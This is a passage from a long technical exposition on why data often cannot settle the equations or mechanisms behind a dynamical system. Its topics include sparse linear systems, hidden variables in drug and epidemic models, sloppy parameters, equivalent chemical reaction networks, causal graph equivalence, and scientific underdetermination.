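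Chaos does not reliably protect a method from noise or reliably harm it. When the noise was 10% of each variable's variation, SINDy with simple derivative estimates scored 0.55 on the least chaotic setting, 0.44 on the most chaotic and 0.30 on the large cycle. At 20% noise, PySR's score fell to 0.25 on the most chaotic setting but stayed near 0.47 on the least chaotic setting and the large cycle.

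### Benchmarks full of chaotic systems

Shumaylov and colleagues argue that the field has largely missed these limits because its benchmarks are mostly chaotic systems. A method tested on the Lorenz attractor works with data that fit only one analytic law, so a good score there is weak evidence of how it will perform on a system that settles into a steady rhythm. In their own test on Lorenz-96, another simplified atmosphere model, predictions outside the training region failed when the model was not chaotic and began to succeed as it became chaotic.

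This matters most in engineering, because engineers design machines to be stable and predictable, and a machine in normal operation visits few states. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that the contrast helps explain why machine learning has done well at weather forecasting and less well in many engineering applications. Weather forecasters also have vast archives of data and good physical models, which may account for some of the difference.

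The benchmark criticism is valid without it, but chaotic tests are not necessarily easy for every method. Gallo and colleagues note that earlier comparisons across different systems found no consistent relation between the amount of chaos and success. Those comparisons changed the equations along with the motion, so a hard equation could have hidden the advantage of informative data. Anyone relying on a method's published scores should check whether the test systems moved in a similar way to their own.

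### Linear systems with few connections

Restricting the search to linear laws was enough to identify the oscillator. In a linear system with n variables, each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables, written x′ = Ax. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix A is the effect of variable j on variable i. Stanhope, Rubin and Swigon proved in 2014 that almost every such system is identifiable from one perfectly recorded trajectory. Sparse systems, in which most variables have no effect on most others, can be exceptions, though practitioners often shorten the result to "linear systems are identifiable". *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) explains why these exceptions occur.

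Identification fails exactly when the trajectory starts in an invariant subspace, a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin that trajectories never leave. In the previous section's example, dx/dt = x and dy/dt = x + y, that subspace is the line x = 0. For most matrices a random starting point avoids every such subspace, but for some matrices every starting point lies in one. If dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y, every trajectory runs straight to the origin with the ratio y/x fixed. On a trajectory where y = 2x, for instance, dx/dt = −y/2 fits as well as the true law.

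This happens when two independent directions grow or decay at exactly the same rate. In a dense matrix, one filled with random nonzero numbers, this has probability zero, but in a sparse matrix two directions can easily share a rate of zero. Suppose nothing affects genes 1 and 2, so their activities stay at 2 and 3, and gene 1 drives gene 3 according to x₃′ = 3x₁. Gene 3's activity then rises at a rate of 6, and x₃′ = 2x₂ fits equally well. No recording from this start can show which gene drives gene 3, and other starting levels cause the same problem with different numbers.

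Casolo and colleagues calculate how often this must happen if each entry of A is zero with probability p, independently of the others. A column contains only zeros with probability q = pⁿ. If two columns do, all n rates of change depend on only n − 2 variables, so at least two separate weighted sums of the variables never change, and they cause the same trouble as the two constant genes. The probability of at least two such columns is

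1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

For ten variables and 80% zeros, q = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, and the formula gives 0.29. At 90% zeros, q ≈ 0.349 and it gives 0.91. At 50% zeros, it gives about 0.00004. These are lower bounds, since other patterns of zeros can also make a system unidentifiable.

For large systems, almost all matrices fail when the share of zeros is clearly above 1 − ln(n)/n, and almost none fail when it is clearly below. Casolo and colleagues compare this threshold with published gene networks. A poplar network of 1,690 genes has 99.68% zeros, just above its threshold of 99.57%. A network of 2,864 genes in thale cress, a common laboratory plant, is also just above its threshold. They caution that such networks are incomplete and may contain errors.

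A more serious problem with the comparison is that the networks list only which genes regulate which, while A must also include each variable's effect on itself. Most gene products decay, which puts a nonzero number in every column. If each one decays at its own rate, even a very sparse random system is almost always identifiable. But equal decay rates leave the invariant subspaces unchanged, so the system is as ambiguous as it would be without decay. Equal rates are plausible because cell growth dilutes all stable proteins at the same rate. Still, the counts of zeros alone do not show that real gene networks are unidentifiable.

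Two laws can also be hard to tell apart when the trajectory starts only near the invariant line. If the example with dx/dt = x starts at x = 0.001 and y = 1, the law dy/dt = x + y gives y = (1 + 0.001t)eᵗ, and dy/dt = 5x + y gives y = (1 + 0.005t)eᵗ. The two solutions differ by 0.4% after one time unit and by 1% after about two and a half. Casolo and colleagues prove a general bound showing that the closer the start is to an invariant subspace, the longer two candidate laws can remain indistinguishable.

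They then tested whether estimation methods get around the problem, for instance by favoring sparse answers. They simulated noise-free systems of 3 to 50 variables, with 100 random matrices for each size and level of sparsity, and fitted them with SINDy and with a neural ODE, a neural network that represents the rates of change. To separate identifiability from poor fitting, they kept only the fits that closely reproduced the recorded trajectory. Even so, both methods got more of the connections wrong as the true matrices became sparser. The neural ODE failed even though the researchers chose how strongly to push it toward sparse answers by comparing its results with the true number of zeros. SINDy seemed to do better on small, extremely sparse systems, but it sets small coefficients to zero, which is nearly always correct when almost every true entry is zero.

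In a further test, both methods made larger errors when the trajectory started closer to an invariant subspace. Longer recordings generally reduced the neural ODE's error, except when the trajectory started closest to the subspace, where the error stayed about the same for every duration tried.

A researcher who can push the system while recording it can learn more. If the inputs can steer a linear system to every state, and they vary enough, one experiment determines the whole matrix. For systems that the inputs cannot fully steer, *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) works out which part of the system a given experiment determines and gives a formula for all the systems that remain possible. A researcher can then report the connections in the determined part as findings and leave the others open, even though the fitted matrix also contains numbers for those.

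## Look for hidden variables and parameters the measurements cannot fix

The checks so far assume that the researcher measures every variable in the law, which is often impossible. Health services count reported cases rather than infections, and sensors on a spinning rotor may record its sideways movement but not its tilt. When a variable is hidden, the measurements may not determine every parameter in a correct equation, and several equations with different terms may fit them.

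Sometimes the data show that a variable is missing. If the measured variables alone determined how a system changes, the system would change in the same way every time it returned to the same measured state. If the changes differ by more than noise can explain, something unmeasured is affecting the system.

### What perfect measurements would determine

A model is structurally identifiable if perfect measurements of its observed outputs would determine its parameters. According to *Identifiability and Observability in Epidemiological Models* (Hamelin, Iggidr and colleagues, 2020), Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström introduced the term in 1970 for compartmental models, which track how a substance moves between parts of a body or other system. The analysis assumes that the equations have the correct form and tests only whether their parameters can be determined.

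Suppose a drug moves between blood and tissue, and a doctor can measure only x, the amount in the blood. The amount in the tissue, z, is hidden:

x′ = −ax + bz, z′ = cx − dz.

The drug leaves the blood at rate a and the tissue at rate d. Of these losses, c is the part that passes from blood to tissue and b the part that returns. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, use the same pair of equations to show how to eliminate a hidden variable:

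1. Solve the first equation for the hidden part: bz = x′ + ax.
2. Differentiate the first equation: x″ = −ax′ + bz′.
3. Replace z′ using the second equation: x″ = −ax′ + bcx − d(bz).
4. Replace bz using step 1 and collect terms: x″ + (a + d)x′ + (ad − bc)x = 0.

The last equation contains only x and its derivatives, so blood measurements can determine a + d and ad − bc but not the four separate rates. If a = 2 and b, c and d are all 1, the two combinations are 3 and 1. Swapping the values of a and d leaves both combinations unchanged, but the body then removes the drug from the tissue instead of the blood. If the tissue already holds an unknown amount of the drug, no blood measurements can distinguish the two mechanisms.

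If b and c were known, only two pairs of values for a and d would remain. Mathematicians call such parameters locally identifiable, since the values that fit are isolated points. Injecting the drug when the tissue contains none works better, because the amount in the blood then starts to fall at rate a, which shows whether a is 2 or 1. We can then find d and the product bc, but not b and c individually, because doubling c and z while halving b doesn't change the amount in the blood.

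*Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (2020) shows that this method can miss unidentifiable parameters. When the starting state is unknown, any parameter that the final equation does not fix is unidentifiable, but a parameter that it appears to fix may be unidentifiable too.

### An epidemic with an unknown share of reported cases

Hamelin and colleagues warn that many epidemic modellers skip this analysis. They propose a model, take some parameters from the literature and fit the rest. The standard SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered) shows what can go wrong. If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population,

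S′ = −βSI, I′ = βSI − γI,

where β is the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. Health services report an unknown fraction k of current infections, so the data are y = kI.

Early in an epidemic of a new disease nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is about 1 and y′ = (β − γ)y. As Trejo and Hengartner (2020), in *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, point out, the growth rate is the same whatever fraction of infections is reported. The early data therefore determine β − γ and nothing else about the disease. Two quite different epidemics can both grow by 0.2 per day, which doubles cases every three and a half days:

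| | Short infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Early growth, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average infectious period | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| Reproduction number β/γ | 1.7 | 3 |
| Growth after transmission is halved | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Share eventually infected without intervention | 68% | 94% |

Two epidemics can grow at the same rate but have different reproduction numbers. The reproduction number is how many people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Halving transmission would end an epidemic with a reproduction number below 2 but only slow one with a number above 2, so a government cannot choose a policy from the growth rate alone.

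The most direct way to separate β from γ is to follow individual patients and measure how long they remain infectious. An average of 10 days gives γ = 0.1, and the growth rate then gives β = 0.3. The reported fraction is still unknown, but testing a random sample of the population would reveal it.

Final size can also distinguish the two epidemics. *On parameter identifiability in network-based epidemic models* (2022) shows that the early growth rate and the final share infected together determine the transmission and recovery rates. But this requires a count of infections, not just reported cases. If every case were reported in the first epidemic and 72% in the second, the reported totals would be the same.

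The shape of the whole curve contains more information than its total. From the model, y′/y = βS − γ. Differentiating this and eliminating S and I gives

(y′/y)′ = −(β/k)(y′ + γy),

which determines γ and β/k. Kubik, Ivorra and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models*, find that a perfect record of y determines γ, β/k, βS₀ and kI₀, where S₀ and I₀ are the shares at the start. The reproduction number at the start, βS₀/γ, follows from these. But the same curve fits a population in which everyone is susceptible and half of infections are reported, and one in which half the people are already immune, every infection is reported and β is twice as high. Immunity that wears off removes this ambiguity. Kubik and colleagues prove that the data then determine all the parameters and the starting state, except for certain starting states such as equilibrium.

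Trejo and Hengartner assumed that the recovery time was known and used COVID-19 case counts from eight countries in the Americas up to May 2021 to estimate the fraction of infections that were reported. For Mexico they obtained 6.7% (95% interval 6.1% to 7.6%), while other researchers had assumed 20% or 40%. They considered the low figure real because the model fit well and the interval was narrow, but neither is strong evidence. The estimate depends partly on how fast growth slows as people become immune, and growth also slows when people avoid one another. The interval could be just as narrow if avoidance had caused the slowdown instead of immunity. An antibody survey would be a better check.

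### What noisy measurements determine

Parameters are practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand fix them with useful precision. The last equation shows why parameters can be structurally but not practically identifiable early in an epidemic. Growth starts to slow with the first infection, so a perfect record would determine γ almost immediately, but in real data the slowdown is far too small to measure until a sizeable share of the population has been infected.

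*Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) simulated an outbreak among 10 million people with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, which gives a reproduction number of 3. The researchers added noise to the daily counts and fitted the model 1,000 times, using data up to the peak on about day 120. The estimates of β and γ lay close to a line of constant β − γ. The estimated reproduction number ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though over half the population had been infected by the peak.

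They also derived an approximate formula for how much the epidemic changes when both rates move along this line. Raising each by 0.035 lowers the reproduction number from 3 to 2.3. By day 80 this changes the total number of infections by only about 18,500, while the noise in a single day's count had a standard deviation of about 32,000. That noise is large for day 80, when only about 15,000 people were newly infected, and more accurate counts would narrow the range. But other features of the simulation made fitting easier, since the program was given the reported fraction and the initial number of infections.

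Profile likelihood shows such problems one parameter at a time. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under given parameter values. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009) applied the method to partly observed systems in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models by exploiting the profile likelihood*. The researcher fixes one parameter at one value, refits all the others and records the best likelihood, then repeats this for a range of values. The values at which the likelihood stays above about 15% of its maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

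If the data determine the parameter well, the profile peaks and drops below the 15% line on both sides. A completely flat profile indicates a structural problem, because the other parameters can compensate exactly for any change in this one. A profile that peaks but levels off above the line on one or both sides indicates a practical problem. The parameter has a best estimate, but its interval has no limit in that direction, though more or better data may set one.

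In the early epidemic, the best-fitting β is 0.3 when γ is fixed at 0.1 and 0.5 when γ is fixed at 0.3, with almost no loss of fit. The profile of γ is therefore nearly flat, while the profile of β − γ has a sharp peak. Plotting the refitted β against γ gives the line β = γ + 0.2, which shows that the data determine the difference β − γ. Error bars computed only from the curvature at the best fit can miss a profile that levels off further away.

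### Do loose parameters matter if the predictions are good?

Models with dozens of parameters usually have many flat or nearly flat directions. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) calculated how strongly the outputs of 17 published models respond to changes in different combinations of parameters. In every model, a few "stiff" combinations had large effects, and the effects of the others declined steadily over many factors of ten. They called such models sloppy. In the early epidemic, β − γ is a stiff combination and β + γ is a sloppy one.

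In a model of how cells respond to growth factors, fitting all the parameters together gave precise predictions, though most individual values remained very uncertain. Measuring the parameters one by one worked less well, because a single imprecise value could spoil a prediction. Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should focus on predictions rather than parameters. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) reports a similar pattern for epidemics. The growth rate becomes clear first, and the SIR model forecasts the timing and height of the peak better than it estimates the transmission and recovery rates.

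In *Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design* (2010), Apgar, Witmer and colleagues objected that the uncertainty came from the choice of experiments. In simulations of the same kind of growth-factor model, no single experiment determined all 48 parameters, but five complementary experiments together determined them to within about 10%. The experiments combined different growth-factor doses with changes in gene activity.

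White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) replied to this line of work in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*. Every model leaves out some details, and experiments varied enough to determine all its parameters may also make the missing details matter. In their two biological examples, well-chosen experiments gave accurate parameters but made the model less predictive. Apgar and colleagues had generated their data from the model itself, so their model had no missing details.

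Both sides have a point, depending on the prediction. In the epidemic, the number of cases next week depends almost entirely on β − γ, so a forecast doesn't need the separate rates. But the effect of halving transmission depends on the combination of rates that the data constrain poorly. Researchers can check how well the data constrain any prediction by computing its profile, as they would for a parameter.

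### Different equations with the same output

The discussion so far has assumed that the form of the equations is known. Equation discovery also has to find the form, which makes hidden variables a bigger problem. Loman and colleagues prove that when the right-hand side of every equation is unknown, the data determine the equations only if every variable is measured.

Knowing part of the equations may or may not help. Loman and colleagues study two quantities, p and q, that activate each other:

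p′ = f(q) − cp, q′ = p − dq.

The function f, which describes how q activates p, is unknown, as are the decay rates c and d. If only q is measured, eliminating p gives

q″ = −(c + d)q′ + f(q) − cdq.

In their simulation, c was 0.8, d was 0.3 and f levelled off at 1.3 for large q. If the decay rates c and d are both 0.55 instead, their sum is unchanged, and adding 0.0625q to f compensates for the change in their product. The new f never levels off, so measurements of q can't show whether the activation saturates, which is often what a biologist wants to know. Measuring p instead determines c, d and f, as long as f is not a straight line and meets a mild technical condition. Loman and colleagues confirmed this by fitting neural networks to simulated data. The 25 best fits all recovered f when p was measured, but gave a wide range of functions that matched the data equally well when q was measured.

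The same problem affects models of predators and prey. If a researcher counts only the prey and the two interaction terms are separate unknown functions, the data determine the prey's own growth rate but not the predators' numbers, not even up to a constant factor. The same prey counts can fit a threefold or a ninefold increase in predators. If the two interaction terms have the same form apart from a constant, the data do determine the predators' numbers up to a constant factor.

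### What discovery programs recover

*A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025) presents JSINDy, a version of SINDy that estimates the missing values and the equations together. The researchers tested it on the chaotic Lorenz system,

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = xy − 8z/3,

with noisy readings of x and y but none of z. The program knew only that there were three variables. Its equations predicted x and y for four more cycles before chaos made the forecast diverge, but they had 16 terms where the true ones have seven.

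Preferring fewer terms could not have singled out the true equations, because a second system, also with seven terms, gives exactly the same x and y. Replacing z with a new hidden variable w = z − 28 turns the last two equations into y′ = −y − xw and w′ = xy − 8w/3 − 74.7. The term 28x is gone and a constant has appeared. JSINDy's answer was close to a rescaled version of this second system, with several small terms added. One of them makes the hidden variable act directly on x, which is an error because x′ depends only on x and y however the hidden variable is defined.

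When the program instead received readings of all three variables, but only one at a time, it recovered every true term with accurate coefficients and added one false constant. Measuring a variable only some of the time is much less of a problem than never measuring it.

The guarantee that Morina and colleagues prove for recovering equations from incomplete measurements also depends on this difference. As the measurements become complete and the noise disappears, their method converges to a law with the smallest penalty among those that fit the data. If only one law fits, the method converges to it. The proof assumes that the program can express the true law and that complete measurements would determine the state uniquely. The theorem therefore covers blurred or infrequent readings but not a variable that stays hidden.

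Their simulations, which began with only the slower variations in the data and then added faster ones, also show that the guarantee holds only in the limit. With the most complete data, the best run on a model of two competing species gave −0.97x² − 1.97xy + 2.91x, while the true expression was −x² − 2xy + 3x. For bacterial respiration, whose law contains a ratio, the best formula for one of the two equations still had the wrong terms.

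Other researchers accept that the program will find the hidden variables in unfamiliar units or mixtures. *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (2026) counts a discovered equation as correct if rescaling, shifting and mixing its variables turns it into the physical one. *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves a stricter result for polynomial laws with few terms. If the program has separated the hidden variables from one another, each true variable equals a constant times a power of a learned one. Even so, a learned variable might be the square root of a concentration, and its equation would then have different terms from the equation for the concentration itself.

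A more modest aim is to describe only how the hidden variables affect the measured ones. *Positive-Real Identification of Sparse Mori-Hamiltonians from Partial Observations* (2026) derives an equation for the observed motion alone and recovers the hidden part of the system only under stronger conditions. Ayoubi and Piramoon (2026), in *SPIRAL-PO*, apply this approach to a spinning rotor whose tilt is hidden. They assume that the tilt's effect at each moment depends only on the rotor's measured position and velocity and its known speed. The assumption holds only roughly, since their candidate terms captured 63% of the effect in one direction and 76% in the other even without noise. They therefore treat the fitted coefficients as approximations rather than physical constants.

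In simulations with 2% noise, their method always detected the two effects of the tilt they were looking for, one from the spin and one from stiffness in the bearings. They then removed each effect from the simulation and ran the method again. It never reported the missing stiffness effect, but it reported the missing spin effect in 15% to 25% of runs. Removing a mechanism is a useful control for any discovery program because it shows how often the program finds something that is not there.

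On a real rotor, the method seemed to find both effects when Ayoubi and Piramoon assumed the rotor slowed at a constant rate. When they used its measured speed instead, both disappeared, and only a speed-dependent stiffening remained. Simulations showed that an error in the assumed speed alone could produce both terms.

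## Ask whether a correct equation leaves several mechanisms open

Suppose a program has found the right equation, the researcher has measured every variable, and the data determine every coefficient. The mechanism may still be open, because different parts and interactions can obey the same equation. The ball in the closed cabin was a simple case, since gravity and a rocket engine each gave it the same motion. For chemical reactions, mathematicians have worked out in detail when different mechanisms share the same equations.

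### One set of equations, two chemistries

Imagine a substance A whose molecules break up in two ways, each at rate k:

A → 2B, A → 2C.

Chemists usually assume mass-action kinetics, in which a reaction's speed is proportional to the product of the concentrations of the substances it consumes. Each of the two reactions removes A at rate kA, so A disappears at rate 2kA. B appears at rate 2kA because A → 2B makes two molecules of B at a time, and C appears at the same rate.

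Now imagine that A has only one reaction, at rate 2k:

A → B + C.

A again disappears at rate 2kA, and each break-up makes one B and one C. Both chemistries therefore obey

A′ = −2kA, B′ = 2kA, C′ = 2kA.

Measurements of these concentrations can't distinguish the two, however precise the equations become. But the difference matters to a manufacturer who wants C without B. An inhibitor might block A → 2B and leave A → 2C running, but A → B + C always makes B along with C. Mixtures of all three reactions also give the same equations if A → 2B and A → 2C each run at the same rate a, anywhere between 0 and k, and A → B + C runs at 2k − 2a.

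In *Identifiability of chemical reaction networks*, Craciun and Pantea (2007) explain when to expect this. They write each reaction as a list of changes in the number of molecules. In the order A, B, C, the lists are (−1, 2, 0) for A → 2B, (−1, 0, 2) for A → 2C and (−1, 1, 1) for A → B + C, which is the average of the other two. When a chemist knows which reactions occur, the equations determine all their rates if and only if the lists for reactions with the same reactants are linearly independent. Features in a linear equation had to meet the same condition.

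If the chemist doesn't know which reactions occur, the same equations may fit more than one reaction network. In one of Craciun and Pantea's examples, a substance A₀ breaks up into A₁ + A₂, 2A₁ or 2A₃ at rates 2/9, 1/6 and 11/18. In a rival network, it breaks up into A₁ + A₃, 2A₂ or 2A₃ at rates 5/9, 1/9 and 1/3. Both turn one unit of A₀ into 5/9 of A₁, 2/9 of A₂ and 11/9 of A₃, although they share only one reaction. In general, two networks can have the same equations if, for each combination of reactants, positive rates can be chosen so that both networks give the same total change.

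Craciun and Pantea also thought that the two networks must start from the same sets of ingredients. Szederkényi (2009), in *Comment on "Identifiability of Chemical Reaction Networks"*, gave a counterexample. For instance, if X → 2X and X → nothing run at equal rates, they cancel in the concentration equations, so a network may contain both reactions even though the equations show no sign of them.

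Three substances allow 72 reactions if each side has one or two molecules, but the equations have only 27 coefficients, one for each substance paired with each of the nine possible sets of ingredients. Craciun and Pantea show that 30 of the reactions can reproduce every set of equations that the 72 can. A program that looks for the shortest list of reactions may therefore leave out reactions that occur.

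For questions about concentrations alone, this does no harm and can even help. Craciun and Pantea studied a simple network to prove that a more complicated one with the same equations can't have several steady states.

A chemist who measures only concentrations can still distinguish networks by changing the conditions. *Algebraic Methods for Inferring Biochemical Networks* (2008) notes that experimenters often collect data under many conditions that change the reaction rates. Warming the mixture would probably speed up A → 2B and A → 2C by different amounts, so B and C would no longer appear equally fast, whereas A → B + C makes equal amounts of both at any temperature.

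### Count molecules instead of measuring concentrations

Observing the products of a single break-up of A is enough to tell the mechanisms apart, because they are either one B and one C or two of the same kind. Concentration measurements don't reveal the difference because they average over many break-ups. After N break-ups, A → B + C has produced exactly N molecules of B, while the two separate reactions have produced N on average, with a standard deviation of √N. That is a variation of 10% for 100 molecules, but one part in ten billion for 10²⁰ molecules in a test tube.

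Enciso, Erban and Kim (2020) work out a similar case in *Identifiability of Stochastically Modelled Reaction Networks*. Molecules of X appear one at a time at rate 1, or four at a time at rate 1/4, and in both cases each molecule decays at rate 1. The average number of molecules, x, follows x′ = 1 − x either way. But the variance settles at 1 when the molecules appear singly and at 2.5 when they appear in fours, so repeated counts can distinguish the two mechanisms.

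They also prove that if no reaction in a mass-action network consumes more than N molecules, the rates of all the jumps in molecule numbers, from every state with up to N molecules in total, determine both the reactions and their rates. The ambiguity can return if a conservation law keeps the system out of some of those states. Suppose there are always ten molecules, each either A or B, and each A turns into B spontaneously at rate 9. The jumps would have the same rates if each A were instead converted by collisions, at rate 1 for each of the other nine molecules. With twenty molecules, each A would still convert at rate 9 spontaneously, but at rate 19 through collisions. As with energy in a pendulum, the researcher has to change the conserved quantity to learn how it affects the law.

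Knowing the size of the fluctuations isn't always enough to identify the mechanism. Faul, Hoessly and Xia (2025), in *Identifiability of SDEs for reaction networks*, study the diffusion approximation, which replaces whole-number counts with a continuous quantity that has the same average drift and size of random variation. They show that different networks can have the same approximation. For example, adding molecules in pairs at rate 4 gives an average of 8 new molecules per unit of time, with a variance of 16. Adding single molecules at rate 3, pairs at rate 1 and triples at rate 1 gives the same average and variance. An experimenter would need to see individual arrivals, or the detailed distribution of counts, to distinguish the two networks.

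### Causal graphs that imply the same correlations

Many proposed mechanisms concern which variable affects which, and the evidence for them is often a set of correlations. A causal graph represents such a proposal by drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, compare four graphs of three variables:

| Graph | Without intervention | If someone sets b |
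|---|---|---|
| a → b → c | a and c are independent once b is known | only c responds |
| a ← b ← c | a and c are independent once b is known | only a responds |
| a ← b → c | a and c are independent once b is known | both respond |
| a → b ← c | a and c are independent until b is known | neither responds |

The graphs a → b → c, a ← b ← c and a ← b → c can produce exactly the same data. The probability of a pair of values for a and b equals both P(a)P(b|a) and P(b)P(a|b), where P(b|a) is the probability of b given a. Any distribution that arises when a causes b could therefore arise when b causes a. The graph a → b ← c differs because its two causes, a and c, are independent of each other, which the data can reveal.

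Verma and Pearl prove that two graphs without loops are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and arrows from two unlinked causes meet in the same places. Researchers call a set of equivalent graphs a Markov equivalence class. The definition of equivalence compares only the data that arise when nobody intervenes, although Verma and Pearl describe equivalent models as ones that no experiment could distinguish. As the table shows, setting b separates all four graphs.

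*Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) states that observation alone can identify only the equivalence class of a causal graph, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the distributions. *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* (Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier count of all graphs with up to ten variables, in which the classes held about four graphs on average and about a quarter of them held only one. Interventions divide these classes into smaller ones.

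Katz and colleagues also prove that in larger random graphs with a fixed share of all possible links, the expected number of interventions needed to determine every arrow levels off as the number of variables grows. But in such graphs each variable gains neighbours as the graph grows, and many arrows point to the same variable. Sparse systems can be harder. For example, a chain of 100 variables in which no two arrows point to the same variable is one of 100 equivalent graphs, because any of the variables could be the origin.

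A hidden common cause can also make two variables correlate when neither affects the other. And if one variable affects another by two routes that exactly cancel, they appear unconnected in the data. Discovery methods usually assume that no such cancellation occurs, because it requires exceptional parameter values. This assumption is less safe for regulated systems. For example, a good thermostat makes indoor temperature almost independent of the weather, even though the weather constantly affects it.

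### Causes observed only through proxies

Researchers often cannot measure causes directly, so they record proxies, which are measurements that depend on a cause. McCormick finds that perfect knowledge of the proxies would not be enough to identify the hidden causes. This holds even under the generous assumptions that each cause has its own group of proxies and that a noise-free reading of that group would determine the cause's value.

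The proof works by relabelling. Suppose a sensor reading x equals the logarithm of a hidden dose s. We can define a new hidden cause z = log s and say that the sensor reads z directly. Both accounts give the same readings, but they differ on what the sensor measures and how the cause acts. An effect proportional to z rises by a fixed amount each time s doubles, so a researcher could report either a proportional response to z or diminishing returns from s.

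Noise doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the sensor produces a spread of readings for each value of s, we can assign the same spread to the corresponding value of z, and the distribution of readings is again unchanged. If nothing identifies which group of proxies belongs to which cause, we can also swap the causes' names. From the readings alone, we can learn only facts that relabelling can't change, such as whether two hidden causes are independent. To learn the scale of s, we have to calibrate the sensor with known doses.

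### Mendel's peas without the records of the crosses

McCormick illustrates the role of experimental design with a simulation of Gregor Mendel's pea plants. Mendel crossed plants that always had round yellow seeds with plants that always had wrinkled green ones. All the offspring had round yellow seeds. When he crossed those hybrids with one another, the next generation had round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds in a 9:3:3:1 ratio.

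In Mendel's explanation, each plant carries two hereditary factors for each trait and passes on one of them at random. Round dominates wrinkled, yellow dominates green, and the two traits are inherited independently. McCormick compares this with a deliberately crude rival model in which each seed is round with probability 3/4 and yellow with probability 3/4, regardless of its parents. Since 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, the rival model predicts the same 9:3:3:1 proportions.

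A testcross distinguishes Mendel's rule from its rival. If a hybrid mates with a wrinkled-green plant, Mendel's rule predicts that a quarter of the offspring will fall in each category, because the hybrid passes on the dominant factor for each trait half the time. The rival still predicts a 9:3:3:1 ratio.

The simulation has two regimes. In one, the data are 6,000 offspring of crosses between hybrids, with no record of the type of cross. In the other, the data are 1,200 offspring from each of four labelled crosses: the cross between hybrids, the testcross and two crosses that each follow a single trait. McCormick trained 60 small neural networks in each regime to predict the offspring's appearance from the parents'. Within a regime, the networks differed only in the random numbers used in training. McCormick then had each network predict the offspring of a round-yellow plant and a wrinkled-green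 plant.

The parents' appearance can't settle this question, because the round-yellow plant could be pure-bred or a hybrid. The label shows which it is. If the plant is pure-bred, all the offspring will be round-yellow, as in Mendel's original cross. If it is a hybrid, the four types are equally likely.

To measure disagreement, McCormick added up the differences between each network's four probabilities and the group average, then averaged the totals:

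| | No labels, one type of cross | Labels and extra crosses |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 networks | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Networks that predicted nearly as well as the best | 0.095 | 0.029 |

With the labels and extra crosses, the best networks gave each type a probability between 0.24 and 0.26, close to Mendel's 0.25. Without them, the best networks gave round-yellow a probability of almost one half on average.

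The labels alone do not explain this improvement. The networks with labels had also trained on testcrosses, the kind of cross McCormick asked about, while the networks without labels had seen only round-yellow parents and never a wrinkled-green one. The simulation shows that better experiments help as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra crosses.

The results also show that models can agree fairly closely and still be wrong. On the same scale, the average answer of the best networks without labels was off by about 0.4 or more, roughly four times their disagreement with one another. A researcher who trained 60 models and judged their error by how closely they agreed would have badly underestimated it.

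### Rivals that nobody has thought of

In philosophy, underdetermination means that the evidence does not settle which theory to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the modern debate to the French physicist Pierre Duhem in the early twentieth century.

Duhem argued that scientists can never test a hypothesis in isolation, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments and surroundings. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law and attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but in that case Newton's law was wrong. If a machine-discovered law fails in a new experiment, the researcher has to check the sensors and the setup before rejecting it.

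Duhem also argued that refuting one theory does not prove its rival. Physicists once expected an experiment on the speed of light in water to decide whether light was made of particles or was a wave in a medium. Duhem asked why light could not be something else.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford developed this worry into the problem of unconceived alternatives, which Lawrence Sklar had raised in 1975, according to the philosophy index PhilPapers. Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory available when the evidence supported another theory equally well that nobody had yet imagined. In equation discovery, every law outside a program's function class is an unconceived alternative, as the Korteweg–De Vries equation was for a search limited to linear terms.

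Some philosophers go further and claim that every theory has rivals that no possible evidence could exclude. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, objects that this claim depends on a poor account of evidence, in which data equally support every theory that implies them. For example, the theory that the world began in 4004 BC with its fossils already in place implies the same fossils as ordinary geology, but nothing about the fossils supports that date over any other. Norton is right that agreement with the data is only part of the evidence. But he accepts that the data available at a given time often don't settle which theory is correct, which is the usual situation with a newly discovered equation.

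The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin add that rivals may be indistinguishable only for a time, since new instruments extend what people can observe. For example, the two chemistries of A were indistinguishable until someone could count molecules as well as measure concentrations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply that a new rival may always replace an eliminated one. No general argument can settle how often that happens, so the researcher has to examine the particular law.

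### Two theories, or one theory in two notations?

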